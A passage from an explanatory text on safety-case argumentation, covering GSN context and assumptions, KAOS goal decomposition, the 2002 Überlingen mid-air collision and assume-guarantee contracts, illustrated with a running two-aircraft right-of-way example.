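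A2, that each crew sees the other in time to act, is partly of this kind. The operator can test how well its own crews keep a lookout, so it can add a goal, G4: "X's crew sees Y in time to act". A2 then covers only Y's crew.

However, the change also affects G2, because GSN elements inherit only from elements above them. While A2 covered both crews, G2 inherited it and needed to be true only when X's crew had seen Y. G4 is beside G2, so G2 doesn't inherit from it. Read literally, G2 now means that X gives way to every aircraft on its right, including those its crew hasn't seen, which will be false on a hazy day. The operator has to reword G2 as "X gives way when its crew sees Y on its right".

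Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, would avoid this problem by putting the subclaims in order and reading each one assuming the earlier ones are true. Subgoals in GSN have no order, so authors have to write such conditions into the goals themselves.

Turning A1 into a goal would cause a different difficulty. The operator could collect incident reports about aircraft that failed to give way, but these would probably show that some crews break the rule, which would contradict the goal "Y follows the same rule". When the evidence doesn't fully support a goal, SCSC advises the author to weaken the goal and then revise every claim above it that depends on it. The operator might end up claiming that failures to give way are rare, and G1 would become the weaker claim that collisions are very unlikely, which is all the evidence ever supported.

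### Three readings of a context element

C1 states that the case covers daytime visual flight only. Suppose X's scheduler now plans a night flight. If C1 only limits the scope of the case, it is still true, and the night flight has no safety argument. If C1 is a claim about how the operator uses X, it is now false. The diagram doesn't show which the operator meant.

Graydon (2014), in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context and Its Role in Assurance Argument Confidence*, analysed this ambiguity in Kelly's thesis and in version 1 of the GSN standard. Patrick Graydon, then at Mälardalen University in Sweden, used an example from the standard, in which the goal "Control System is acceptably safe to operate" has the context "Control System Definition". The author of that context could mean any of three things:

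- **A claim to be checked:** the control system in operation matches the definition. If it doesn't, the argument has a false premise.
- **An identification of the subject:** this is the control system that the argument is about. Such a clarification is neither true nor false.
- **A pointer to a document:** readers can find details of the control system here. The effect on the argument is unclear, because a reader could look up anything in it.

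Graydon argued that the standard rules out treating context as a claim, because it tells authors not to use context for information that supports a claim. The other two readings remained possible. A discussion with Kelly suggested a fourth, in which the lower goals inherit the reader's understanding of "control system" rather than the document itself.

No single reading fits all the published examples. In one, Kelly defines "sufficient" as meeting a target failure rate, which explains a term. In another, the context is "Operating Role and Context", but the goal beside it mentions no role, so the context looks like a pointer to background information. In a third, Kelly attaches a list of component failure modes to a fault tree. The list shows where the fault tree's data came from, but it doesn't explain a term or help readers interpret the result.

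### Two reviewers and a hazard list

Graydon describes how this ambiguity could lead to an accident. In the example, several reviewers divide a large argument between them. Reviewer A examines the part where the author has attached a hazard list as context, thinks the author is explaining the term "hazard list", sees nothing that could be false, and moves on.

Reviewer B examines goals further down, which inherit the list. B thinks the author has claimed that the list is the right one and has everything the argument needs, assumes somebody has already checked this, and moves on too. Neither reviewer checks the list, so the system may enter service with a serious hazard that nobody has addressed.

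In a similar case, one reviewer treats a document about the operating context as a limit on scope and doesn't check it. Someone else later reads the document's description of how people will use the system and believes that the reviewers confirmed it. X's scheduler could make the same mistake in reverse by assuming that the safety case covers whatever the operator decides to fly.

These cases are hypothetical, and Graydon cites no real review that failed in this way. They are plausible because each reviewer follows a reading that some published guidance supports. Telling reviewers to read the guidance more closely would therefore not solve the problem.

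### Checking context in a separate argument

Reviewer B's reading comes from *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, a 2011 proposal by Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues for a clearer kind of safety case. They observed that writers tend to mix material showing how the design reduces risk with material showing why readers should trust the documents, tests and reasoning. This makes arguments long and rambling, and weaknesses hard to spot.

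They proposed an *assured safety argument*, which keeps the two apart. The safety argument contains only claims about the system, its parts and their properties. A separate confidence argument gives the reasons for believing the safety argument. Small black squares, called assurance claim points, link the two. An author can place one at any of three kinds of connection:

- between a goal and the subgoals that support it, to argue that the subgoals are enough;
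- between a goal or strategy and its context, to argue that the context is suitable;
- between a goal and its evidence, to argue that the evidence is good enough.

Hawkins and colleagues hold that context must be appropriate (right for this system and use) and trustworthy (free from flaws). Their example is an imaginary insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, and the argument divides this claim by hazard into low blood sugar, high blood sugar, electric shock, infection and allergic reaction. The list of credible hazards is context for this split, and its assurance claim point stands for the claim that the list is "complete and correct".

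The confidence argument deals with *assurance deficits*, which are gaps in knowledge that prevent complete confidence. For each one, the author argues that evidence against the claim is unlikely to exist, that the safety argument does not depend heavily on the point, or both. Hawkins and colleagues work through an example for the pump's design documentation:

| Possible problem | Why contrary evidence is unlikely | Why it would matter little |
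|---|---|---|
| A word processor has corrupted the document | Nobody has reported such faults in the program | Tests of the actual pump would reveal the error |
| A patient has altered the pump | Patients are generally responsible, and nobody has reported tampering | The pump's own checks would very probably detect it |

The arguments in the last column are stronger than those in the middle one. A lack of reports is evidence only if people would notice the problem and report it, and a patient who had altered a pump might keep quiet.

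The method also creates a lot of work, as a question about the word processor suggests. Hawkins and colleagues accept that people writing large safety cases may be unable to write a confidence argument for every connection, and advise them to concentrate on the connections that matter most for reducing risk. For the pump, the connection to the hazard list is surely one of these, because all five goals depend on the list, but their worked example deals with the design document instead.

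### Context as a definition

Graydon co-wrote the 2011 paper but argued three years later that the paper's use of context contradicts the GSN standard. According to Graydon, an author who attaches a document as context in an assured safety argument makes two unstated claims: that the document is the kind of thing its label suggests, and that it has every property the argument below requires. Both claims act as premises, even though the author hasn't drawn them as goals.

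Graydon's solution is that context should do nothing except explain terms. Premises go into goals, away goals or justifications, where reviewers will look for them. The proposal has these rules:

- **Form:** an author writes each context element as "X: Y", where X is a term and Y is its explanation.
- **Effect:** readers judge the argument as if the author had replaced X with Y everywhere.
- **Scope:** the explanation applies to the element beside it and to everything that supports that element in the same part of the argument.
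- **Uniqueness:** a term has only one explanation at any one place.
- **No circles:** the author may not explain a term by means of itself, directly or indirectly.
- **Appearance:** explained terms look different from other text, for instance in italics.
- **Plain meaning:** authors avoid terms whose ordinary meaning could mislead readers.

Graydon reworked the insulin pump argument to follow these rules:

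| The 2011 argument | Graydon's version |
|---|---|
| Context: pump design documentation | Context: "insulin pump" means the device described in the design document, as shipped to wholesalers |
| Context: definition of adequately safe and routine use | Context: "adequately safe" has the meaning given in a named standard |
| Context: types of patient and places of use | Context: "routine use" means use that follows the user's guide, for the conditions in the treatment guidelines |
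| Context: list of credible hazards | Context: "identified credible hazards" means those in the hazard log |
| No equivalent | Goal: all credible hazards are adequately managed |
| No equivalent | Goal: the hazard log contains all credible hazards |

The two new goals divide the original step into smaller ones. The top claim now rests on the goal that all credible hazards are adequately managed. That goal rests on the five goals about particular hazards and on the goal that the hazard log is complete. If the log lists every credible hazard and the pump's designers have adequately managed each hazard in it, then they have adequately managed all credible hazards. A reviewer can compare the five goals with the log to confirm that they match.

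Suppose that the pump can overheat and burn the patient's skin, and nobody has thought of this. In the 2011 version, all five hazard goals can still be true, and the missing hazard affects only a context element, which reviewers A and B may each leave to the other to check. In Graydon's version, the same mistake makes a goal false. The new goal doesn't reveal the burn by itself, but it needs support, so reviewers can ask who looked for hazards, what method they used and whether they searched incident reports for similar pumps.

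Because a definition can't be false, Graydon's proposal lets an author remove a problem from the argument by defining a term to exclude it. "Insulin pump" now means the device as shipped, which leaves out a pump that a patient has altered. The 2011 argument at least included a discussion of that possibility. Graydon's version also has no goal at this level stating that the pumps leaving the factory match the design document, although the definition would be of little use if they didn't. Authors who follow Graydon's rules therefore need to work out what must be true for each definition to fit the real system, and add a goal that states it.

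In the collision example, the operator could replace C1 and C2 with a definition of "converge", limited to daytime visual flight and excluding head-on encounters. The argument would then need a goal stating that X flies only in those conditions, supported by dispatch records. This goal would go beside G1 rather than below it, because G1 covers only daytime encounters. Both goals would support a wider claim that X does not collide with other aircraft in service. The scheduler's night flight would make the new goal false, and someone would be responsible for detecting this.

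Graydon accepts that the rules may make diagrams wordier. Graydon also found very few published examples to study, so authors may use context for purposes the proposal doesn't cover.

Rushby prefers Graydon's reading and argues that if context only explains terms, the diagram doesn't need it, because each term could link to its definition instead. In an example from the GSN standard, context makes up more than a third of the elements. Rushby also sees no purpose in assurance claim points on context, since a definition can't be right or wrong. Although that is logically correct, a definition can still be unsuitable. If the author took "adequately safe" from a standard for hospital equipment, and patients use the pump at home, a reviewer should object. Graydon leaves such objections to the ordinary review of the argument, while Hawkins and colleagues mark a place for them in the diagram.

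### What version 3 settles

In version 3, which SCSC published seven years after Graydon's paper, justifications are local. Graydon had considered writing the completeness of the hazard log as a justification, but objected that a justification would affect everything below it and complicate review. That objection no longer applies to justifications, but it still applies to assumptions, which the goals below inherit. Version 3 keeps the rule against using context as support for a claim.

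The same version adds assurance claim points to GSN and improves them by letting an author place the black square either on the arrow to a context element or on the element itself. A square on the arrow concerns whether the document is appropriate, which depends on how the author uses it. A square on the element concerns whether the document is trustworthy, which is a property of the document. In the pump example, the concern that a patient may have altered the pump belongs at the arrow, and the concern about a corrupted file belongs at the element.

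Authors can also put a square on the arrow to an assumption. The operator of X could leave A1 as an assumption and attach a confidence argument explaining why relying on A1 is reasonable. SCSC still calls an assumption an unsubstantiated statement, so A1 would count as unsubstantiated even though it had an argument behind it.

SCSC writes that a contextual statement "makes an assertion in the argument structure", but leaves open what a writer asserts with a two-word reference such as "Hazard list". The writer may be asserting only that this is the list the strategy refers to, or that the list is complete. The rule against using context as support suggests the narrower meaning, but the square for trustworthiness suggests that the writer has claimed something about the list that needs defending. It is also unclear what readers should conclude when there is no square. The writer may be making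 no claim about the list, or may have made one without arguing for it.

The standard's examples treat the completeness of a hazard list in three ways. It is an assumption in the introduction, a matter for the confidence argument in the insulin pump example, and a goal ("All relevant hazards are identified") in the guidance on building arguments from existing evidence. SCSC acknowledges that version 3 doesn't clearly address how the new features interact with one another and with the older guidance, and planned to deal with this in the next version.

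Until that question is settled, the safest choice is to state as a goal that the list is complete, and to use context only to identify the list. Both reviewers would then see a claim that somebody has to support, whichever way they read context. This does add one more goal to the diagram.

### The same information in other notations

Other ways of recording arguments have places for the same information. They differ mainly in whether the author has to support it. For the statement that Y follows the same rule as X, the options are:

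| Notation | Where the statement goes | Does it need support? |
|---|---|---|
| GSN | An assumption beside the strategy | No |
| Toulmin's model | Part of the warrant | Yes, if someone questions it |
| Claims-Argument-Evidence | A side claim on the argument step | Yes |
| SACM | A claim labelled "assumed" | No |

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin's 1950s model of everyday argument strongly influenced the early development of GSN. In this model, data support a claim through a *warrant*, a general rule that permits inferring the claim from the data. *Backing* supports the warrant, and a *reservation* lists exceptions. In the collision example, the data are that X follows the right-of-way rule. The warrant is that two aircraft do not collide if their crews see each other and both follow the rule. A reservation could be "unless Y is a glider".

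Authors can record known exceptions in the reservation. Core GSN has no equivalent, although version 3 adds a Challenges relation with which others can object to part of an argument. Rushby, who regrets Toulmin's influence, thinks Toulmin was concerned with subjects such as ethics, where people may not agree on the premises, and gave up the separation between the form of an argument and its subject. The disagreement has little practical effect in this example, because both approaches require somebody to check the premise "Y is not a glider" once the operator has written it.

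Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE), a graphical notation from the British firm Adelard, has no context element. Each argument step can instead have a *side claim*, which Rushby calls a side-warrant, stating the conditions under which the step is valid. When a claim is split by component, the side claim has to ensure that the smaller claims together imply the larger one. For example, suppose a system must respond within 10 milliseconds and its three parts take at most 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds. These add up to 9, so the side claim must state that passing data between the parts takes no more than 1 millisecond in total.

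A side claim for S1 would have to include A1, A2 and a condition that the GSN diagram leaves out, that Y is always on X's right or left. CAE thus prompts authors to ask whether a split is complete. According to a CAE example that Rushby reproduces, side claims, like other subclaims, eventually need evidence.

The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), from the industry standards body Object Management Group (OMG), is a common data format that lets software tools exchange arguments written in different notations. Translating GSN into SACM requires deciding what each GSN element means, and SCSC's *Relationship of GSN to SACM* gives SCSC's choices. A goal becomes a claim, an assumption becomes a claim labelled "assumed", and a justification becomes a claim labelled "axiomatic". A context element that refers to a document becomes a reference to that document, and one that contains an explanation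 becomes an "axiomatic" claim.

An explanation is therefore a claim in SCSC's translation but not in Graydon's proposal. The translation also gives explanatory context and justifications the same label, although in GSN lower goals inherit context but not justifications. Someone reading the argument in SACM could not tell from the label alone whether a statement applied to one goal or to everything below it.

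Draft text for version 2.4 of OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* is closer to Graydon, whose paper it credits. Each context element has a phrase and an explanation of that phrase, with Graydon's rules on scope, uniqueness and circularity. However, authors can omit the explanation if they refer to a document or another element instead. An author could therefore write "hazard list", attach the file and leave reviewers A and B as uncertain as before. An annex to the draft classes a GSN context element as an artefact, the category also used for evidence.

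## How does a decomposition come to depend on what other agents will do?

The operator of X can train its own crews, buy equipment and write procedures, but it can't give orders to Y's crew, and G1 depends on them too. Designers can impose requirements only on what they control, but accidents also involve pilots, drivers and machines outside their control. Software engineers who study requirements have worked out how this dependence gets into a decomposition, which explains where A1 comes from.

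### What makes a split valid

KAOS is a method for working out what a planned system has to do. Axel van Lamsweerde and colleagues at the Université catholique de Louvain in Belgium began developing it in the early 1990s. Engineers start with a broad goal and split it into smaller goals until a single agent can take responsibility for each one. A goal assigned to the software they are building becomes a requirement, while a goal assigned to an agent outside the software becomes an assumption, because the software can't enforce it.

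KAOS also distinguishes assumptions from domain facts. A domain fact, such as an aeroplane's inability to stop in mid-air, holds whatever any agent decides. The claim that Y's crew will turn is an assumption because the crew could choose not to.

A decomposition of a goal G has to meet three conditions. In the formulas, Sub stands for the set of subgoals, As for the assumptions, and Dom for the domain facts.

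- The statements are sufficient for the goal: Sub ∪ As ∪ Dom ⊨ G.
- They do not contradict one another: Sub ∪ As ∪ Dom ⊭ false.
- No subgoal is superfluous: for every subgoal g, (Sub without g) ∪ As ∪ Dom ⊭ G.

The symbol ⊨ means that the statement on the right is true in every situation where all the statements on the left are true. The sufficiency condition is therefore the same test already applied to G2 and G3, with the domain facts listed separately.

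To apply it to the collision example, it helps to write A1 as two statements. A1a is that Y holds its course when X is on its left. A1b is that Y gives way when X is on its right. The proof of G1 then runs as follows:

1. Y is on X's right or on X's left (domain fact, if the case leaves out overtaking and head-on encounters).
2. If Y is on the right, X gives way (G2) and Y holds its course (A1a).
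3. If Y is on the left, X holds its course (G3) and Y gives way (A1b).
4. If one aircraft gives way in time and the other holds its course, they do not collide (domain fact, with A2 providing the time).
5. Therefore X and Y do not collide.

Without A1, lines 2 and 3 describe only what X does, and line 4 no longer applies. The two halves of A1 need different evidence. Reports of aircraft that failed to give way are evidence about A1b, but they don't cover crews that turned when they should have held their course.

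The assumptions must be consistent because anything can be proved from a contradiction. Suppose the operator knows that Y will sometimes be on X's left, but adds the assumption "Y never manoeuvres", perhaps to simplify its simulations. When Y is on X's left, A1b implies that Y gives way, and the new assumption implies that it does not. The operator could prove G1 from this contradiction, but could also prove that X always collides.

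The ban on superfluous subgoals suits software requirements better than safety arguments, because engineers often add backups on purpose. If X carried a warning device that could prevent every collision by itself, G2 and G3 would be logically superfluous, but a sensible operator would keep them. The ban is still useful for finding subgoals that contribute nothing.

### Patterns that engineers prove once

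Proving every split from scratch is tedious. In 1996 Robert Darimont and van Lamsweerde published a set of refinement patterns, which are general forms of split that come with proofs. The proofs are in temporal logic, the logic of statements about what is true next, always or eventually. An engineer can fill in the particulars of a pattern without repeating its proof.

One pattern splits a goal at a milestone, M. The goal "whenever P is true, T is eventually true", written P ⇒ ◊T, becomes P ⇒ ◊M and M ⇒ ◊T. In a hospital, P could be a patient's pulse leaving the safe range, M an alarm and T a nurse attending to the patient. Monitoring software can be responsible for raising the alarm, but not for whether a nurse responds.

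Another pattern splits a goal by cases and requires the cases to cover every situation. S1 is a split of this kind, so applying the pattern would have exposed the missing case of an overtaking aircraft. The alternative, splitting the encounter into stages, would use milestones.

The patterns guarantee only that the conclusion follows. They provide no evidence that the nurse will come.

### When an agent cannot do what a goal requires

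In 2002 Letier and van Lamsweerde, in *Agent-Based Tactics for Goal-Oriented Requirements Elaboration*, dealt with the step of giving goals to agents. They describe each agent by what it can monitor and what it can control. An agent can *realise* a goal if it can ensure the goal by these means without restricting itself more than the goal requires. They prove that an agent can't realise a goal if and only if at least one of five problems is present:

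| Problem | Example | Tactic |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't observe something the goal mentions | An autopilot can't observe whether the aircraft is moving on the runway | Add a goal that something the agent can observe matches it |
| The agent can't control something the goal constrains | Dispatch software can't make an ambulance set off | Split at a milestone, such as an order to the ambulance crew |
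| The goal depends on the future | A crossing gate should be open if no train will arrive soon | Anticipate the event, or loosen the timing |
| Outside circumstances can make the goal impossible | No ambulance is free near the incident | Prevent those circumstances, or weaken the goal |
| The goal has no deadline | A nurse attends to an alarm "eventually" | Add a time limit |

The list of problems is complete, but the list of tactics is not. Letier and van Lamsweerde drew the tactics from published specifications and several industrial projects.

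Letier and van Lamsweerde's autopilot example shows how an assumption enters a decomposition. The goal is to enable reverse thrust whenever the aircraft is moving on the runway. Since the autopilot can't observe this, the engineer changes the condition to "whenever the wheels are turning". Meeting the new goal achieves the original one only if the wheels turn whenever the aircraft moves on the runway. The autopilot can't observe the wheels directly either, so a sensor has to send a pulse when they turn, and the autopilot responds to the pulse. Even if the sensor and autopilot both work correctly, the original goal can fail on a wet runway, where an aircraft can aquaplane, sliding on a film of water without its wheels turning. Letier and van Lamsweerde therefore call the assumption about the wheels too strong.

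The same thing happens on a larger scale in their treatment of London's ambulance service. Within three minutes of an urgent call, the service should mobilise an ambulance that can reach the scene in 11 minutes. By the end of the derivation, the dispatch software only has to issue an order based on the records it holds. Whether an ambulance sets off also depends on:

- a control assistant recording the right address;
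- accurate records of where the ambulances are and which are free;
- ambulance crews acting on their orders;
- a free ambulance within 11 minutes of every location.

The tactics make the software's task possible by assigning the rest of the goal to other agents. An engineer who looked only at the software's requirement would miss most of what the original goal depends on.

Also, an agent that can realise a goal will not necessarily do so. Y's crew is able to give way, but A1 is a prediction about what the crew will choose to do, which the five problems do not cover because they concern only ability.

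### Rebuilding A1 with the tactics

The derivation below is a reconstruction. It applies the KAOS tactics to the collision example and does not come from a published safety case.

The operator first gives G1 to X, but X can't realise it because X doesn't control Y's heading. A split by cases produces G2 and G3, which X can realise, and A1a and A1b, which only Y can realise. X's crew also can't observe Y's exact position and has to judge it from what they see, so the operator also has to state that Y is where X's crew judges it to be. A2 doesn't cover this, since a crew can see an aircraft in time and still misjudge its path.

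A1b has no deadline, so Y's crew could intend to give way but start too late. The operator could change A1b to "when X is on its right, Y begins to give way at least 20 seconds before the crossing point".

X can safely hold its course only if Y is going to give way, which X's crew can't observe in advance. This time limit also solves that problem, because the crew knows when to check. G3 can become "X holds its course until 20 seconds before the crossing point, and then turns away unless Y has begun to give way".

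At 100 knots, X is a little over half a nautical mile from the crossing point when 20 seconds remain. If its crew begins a 90-degree turn at 30 degrees of bank within five seconds, X stays about 300 metres short of Y's track. This figure ignores the wind and the time X takes to roll into the turn. G1 can now be true even if Y never gives way. It may still be false if X turns left to pass behind Y just as Y's crew turns right, late, to pass behind X. The operator has replaced the assumption that Y gives way with a smaller one, that Y doesn't start to give way late.

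The argument always depends on some assumption about Y, because the pilot of a faster aircraft could probably hit X if they wanted to. The operator can exclude deliberate attacks from G1 or assume that nobody will attempt one, and should record the choice either way.

### Rules for systems that nobody controls as a whole

Engineers call aircraft in shared airspace a system of systems, meaning independent systems that operate together for a common purpose, in this case safe passage. Each aircraft makes its own decisions, and their combined behaviour can be hard to predict.

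In 2005 Martin Hall-May, of the University of York, and Kelly proposed controlling such behaviour through a safety policy, a set of rules that limits what each agent may do. They split broad policy goals into narrower ones using patterns based on the KAOS tactics, drew the result in GSN and illustrated it with the UK's Rules of the Air. They wanted these decompositions to be consistent, complete and systematic, and stressed that authors should recognise the contextual assumptions in each split, including what one agent knows about how the others will behave.

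A KAOS proof shows an engineer that A1 is necessary, and a GSN diagram that places A1 beside S1 also shows this to a reviewer who can't read temporal logic.

In 2006 Hall-May and Kelly suggested examining a system of systems from three viewpoints before writing the rules:

- The agent viewpoint describes what each agent can do and how the agents are related. For the collision example, it would include the fact that some gliders carry no radio.
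- The causal viewpoint describes how an agent's actions affect the environment and the other agents.
- The domain viewpoint describes the properties that the author assumes the environment has, such as good visibility.

The causal viewpoint reveals a weakness in A1, which treats Y's conduct as independent of what X does. X's turn may be what makes Y's crew turn. Kelly and colleagues later proposed testing policies in simulations of many agents. Such simulations could show these reactions, provided that the simulated agents react as real ones do.

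A policy also needs someone with the authority to impose it. In *Policy-Guided Collaboration for Enhancing System of Systems Goal Achievement*, Mihret, Axelsson and colleagues simulate a fire in a high-rise building, where ambulances and other services decide for themselves whether to take part. A coordinator can only recommend actions, and learns from the services' responses which recommendations they are likely to accept. The services finished their joint tasks sooner this way than under a conventional approach. Unlike Hall-May and Kelly's policy, which relies on what agents are supposed to do, the coordinator relies on what the services usually do.

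### Four grounds for believing A1

KAOS can show that the operator needs A1, but not that A1 is true. The operator could believe A1 because of a rule, an observed habit, a communicated intention or a physical limit.

The ground may be a rule, such as J1. A rule is a poor ground if it has an exception for Y, if Y's crew doesn't know it, or if another rule requires the opposite. Crews also break rules. The operator would need some evidence about training or enforcement before relying on J1 to predict anything.

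The operator could check radar records of past encounters to see whether Y-type aircraft habitually follow the rule. If they followed it in all of 300 encounters, the operator could be 95% confident that they break it less than about 1% of the time, provided that the encounters were independent and typical. Even that rate may be far too high. Habits also change when conditions do, for instance when a gliding club opens nearby. And the operator must have observed the habit, not just assumed it. For the 737 MAX, reviewers found no studies supporting the assumed pilot reaction times.

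Y's crew might communicate its intention, for example by announcing over the radio that it will pass behind X. This is better evidence about that one encounter than any rule or statistic. It fails if X's crew doesn't hear the message, misunderstands it or receives it too late, or if Y's crew then changes its mind. If operators agree in advance what each will do, they have a contract.

A **physical limit** can make G1 true whatever Y's crew decides. If Y's type can't climb above 12,000 feet and X stays at 20,000, the operator doesn't need A1. This is the strongest of the four grounds, but it fails if the operator is wrong about Y's type or if X has to descend. Physical limits can also weaken the operator's argument, because they restrict helpful actions as well as dangerous ones. For example, a crew that sees the other aircraft three seconds before impact can't avoid it.

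### Überlingen: four parties and two plans

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 carrying cargo and a Tupolev 154 carrying 60 passengers collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on the two aircraft. The German accident investigation bureau (BFU) reconstructed the events in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

Both aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet, the 757 north and the Tupolev west. This put the Tupolev on the 757's right, so the 757 should have given way under the right-of-way rule. The BFU concluded that the rule had no practical significance. The aircraft were closing at about 710 knots in the dark, and neither crew could judge the other's path by eye until it was too late.

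That left an air traffic controller in Zurich and the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which both aircraft carried. TCAS calculates the paths of nearby aircraft from their radio signals. If it predicts a collision, it issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to climb or descend. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one issues an instruction to climb and the other an instruction to descend.

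| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev's crew to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev's crew to climb and the 757's crew to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev's crew |
| 22 | TCAS instructs the 757's crew to descend faster |
| 13 | The 757's crew reports a "TCAS descent" by radio |
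| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev's crew to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

Each party had a task, and each relied on someone else:

| Party | Expected to | Relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Keep the aircraft 7 nautical miles apart, or 1,000 feet apart in height | The Tupolev descending and the 757 staying level |
| TCAS | Issue opposite instructions to the two crews | Both crews starting to comply within five seconds |
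| 757 crew | Follow the advisory at once and report it as soon as practicable | The Tupolev not descending |
| Tupolev crew | Obey the controller, and never manoeuvre against an advisory | The controller having resolved the conflict |

The controller gave the instruction about a minute too late to maintain the required separation, but it could still have prevented the collision. Both aircraft had descended about 1,100 feet when they collided. If either had stayed level, the other would have passed more than 1,000 feet below it.

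Both plans were workable, but the Tupolev descended in the controller's plan and climbed in the TCAS plan. Although the plans contradict each other, each meets the KAOS condition of consistency on its own, and an author checking either one would have found nothing wrong with it. International procedures even required controllers to plan as if no aircraft had TCAS, until a pilot reported following an advisory.

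The BFU believed that the Tupolev's crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not already told them to descend. The controller's instruction therefore changed the behaviour that TCAS depended on.

### How each ground failed at Überlingen

The guidance conflicted on whether pilots should follow TCAS or air traffic control. The Tupolev's flight manual prohibited manoeuvres contrary to a TCAS advisory, but it also described obeying air traffic control as one of the most important ways to avoid collisions and TCAS as an additional instrument. The TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a "backup" to air traffic control. Documents from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body that sets aviation standards, let pilots use their best judgement. A European leaflet clearly told pilots to follow the advisory, but it was not legally binding on either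 operator.

Russia had also published a national rule for aircraft on collision courses at the same height. The crew that sees the other aircraft on its left descends, and the crew that sees it on its right climbs. Following this rule that night would have sent the Tupolev down and the 757 up, the reverse of what TCAS instructed. German rules applied at Überlingen, and the BFU did not list the Russian rule among the causes.

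In Zurich, people relied on a habit of having one of the two controllers on the night roster rest when traffic was light. This had gone on for years with management's knowledge. In May 2001, the same controller was working alone when two aircraft came too close together. The company responded by adding a distance scale to the radar screens.

On the night of the accident, technicians were working on the radar system, so neither that scale nor the visual conflict alert was available. The controller didn't know the alert was missing. The main telephone lines were down, the backup line was faulty, and a late flight to another airport meant the controller had to move between two workstations. Controllers in Karlsruhe noticed the conflict about two minutes before the collision and tried 11 times to telephone Zurich. The Swiss company's safety policy called for regularly assessing changes to its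 systems, but BFU investigators found that nobody had assessed the risks of that night's work or of the night shift.

Communication failed as well. The 757's crew reported its descent as soon as the frequency was free, 23 seconds after the advisory. Both pilots began speaking at once, which made the start incomprehensible, and during the rest another aircraft called the controller on a different frequency. The controller did not hear the report, and nobody on the Tupolev reacted to it. Six seconds before the report, the controller had told the Tupolev's crew that the 757 was ahead to their right, when it was to their left. The TCAS units had exchanged their advisories, but neither could detect what the other aircraft's crew had decided.

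At that speed and in the dark, the crews could not avoid a collision by eye. TCAS could in principle have reversed its instructions when the Tupolev's crew did the opposite of what it advised. But to prevent frequent reversals, its designers allowed one only if the aircraft that would now be told to climb was already more than 100 feet above the other. Both aircraft were descending at nearly the same rate, so they stayed too close in height for a reversal.

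The Tupolev's crew had little experience to help them choose between the controller's instruction and the one from TCAS. They had studied TCAS but had never practised with it in a simulator, and according to their airline, its pilots had never encountered a TCAS event in flight. A copilot with no official role on the flight twice pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, but the instructor in command kept following the controller's instruction.

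### What changed afterwards

Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow an advisory whatever the controller instructs. In 2004 it asked ICAO to make its rules on TCAS uniform and unambiguous, and to develop a way to send advisories to controllers automatically. It also recommended that Switzerland have at least two controllers on active duty in Zurich at all times, and that controllers' workstations indicate when the conflict alert is unavailable. Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, accepted that it had not been running its controller training and safety management properly, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

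The European rules of the air now require pilots to follow a TCAS advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. A later version of TCAS can reverse its advisories when two aircraft stay close in height because one crew is not complying.

The rule on advisories removes the contradiction between the two plans by giving one priority, but it works only if crews know it and have practised obeying TCAS when a controller tells them to do something else. Controllers can no longer assume that an aircraft will stay at its assigned height until they instruct it to leave, because its crew may already be climbing or descending and may not have had time to report it.

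## How can two parties agree what each assumes about the other?

If the operators of X and Y talk to each other, X's operator can replace A1, its prediction about Y's crew, with a promise from Y's operator. Y's operator will want a promise in return, because its own safety case must also assume something about X. Computer scientists have worked out when such an exchange of promises proves anything, and GSN has symbols for recording it. On a public road, however, a safety argument depends on many people who have made no promises.

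### Assuming no more and guaranteeing no less

An assume-guarantee contract pairs what a party assumes about its surroundings with what it guarantees while that assumption holds. Y's operator might offer this one:

- Assumption: X comes into view at least 40 seconds before the crossing point.
- Guarantee: if X is on Y's right, Y begins to give way at least 20 seconds before the crossing point.

Formally, a contract is a pair (A, G) of sets of behaviours, where a behaviour is one complete course of events, such as a single encounter. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) says that a component meets the contract if all its behaviours that lie in A also lie in G. If X comes into view only 35 seconds before the crossing point, the encounter is outside A, so Y can even turn towards X without breaking the contract.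 As with a decomposition, assuming more makes a contract easier to keep.

One contract (A′, G′) refines another (A, G) if A′ ⊇ A and G′ ⊆ G. In words, it assumes no more and guarantees no less. Anything that meets the new contract also meets the old one, so X's operator can accept a refinement without changing its own argument. Suppose Y's operator proposes to change its terms:

| X in view before the crossing point | Y begins to give way before the crossing point | Does it refine the original? |
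|---|---|---|
| At least 40 seconds | At least 20 seconds | (original) |
| At least 30 seconds | At least 25 seconds | Yes |
| At least 50 seconds | At least 25 seconds | No, Y's crew needs more notice |
| At least 30 seconds | At least 15 seconds | No, Y may turn later |

In the third row, X's operator would lose its guarantee for every encounter in which X comes into view between 40 and 50 seconds before the crossing point. A reader could mistake this change for an improvement because Y turns earlier than before.

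### Two promises that prove nothing

Suppose X's operator promises that X will follow the right-of-way rule provided that Y does, and Y's operator promises the same about Y provided that X does. It is tempting to conclude that both aircraft will follow the rule, but there are four possibilities:

| X follows the rule | Y follows the rule | Has X's operator kept its promise? | Has Y's operator kept its promise? |
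|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | No | Yes | Yes |

In the last row, both crews ignore the rule, yet neither operator has broken its promise, because each promise applied only if the other crew followed the rule. The standard method for combining contracts gives the same result: the combined contract guarantees that both aircraft follow the rule only if at least one of them does. GSN forbids circular support for the same reason.

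The operators can repair this by making each promise depend only on the past. Divide the encounter into seconds. X's operator now promises that X will follow the rule in each second if Y has followed it in every earlier second, and Y's operator promises the same in reverse. In effect, each promises never to be the first to break the rule. The proof then goes through time:

1. In the first second there are no earlier seconds, so both conditions hold and both aircraft follow the rule.
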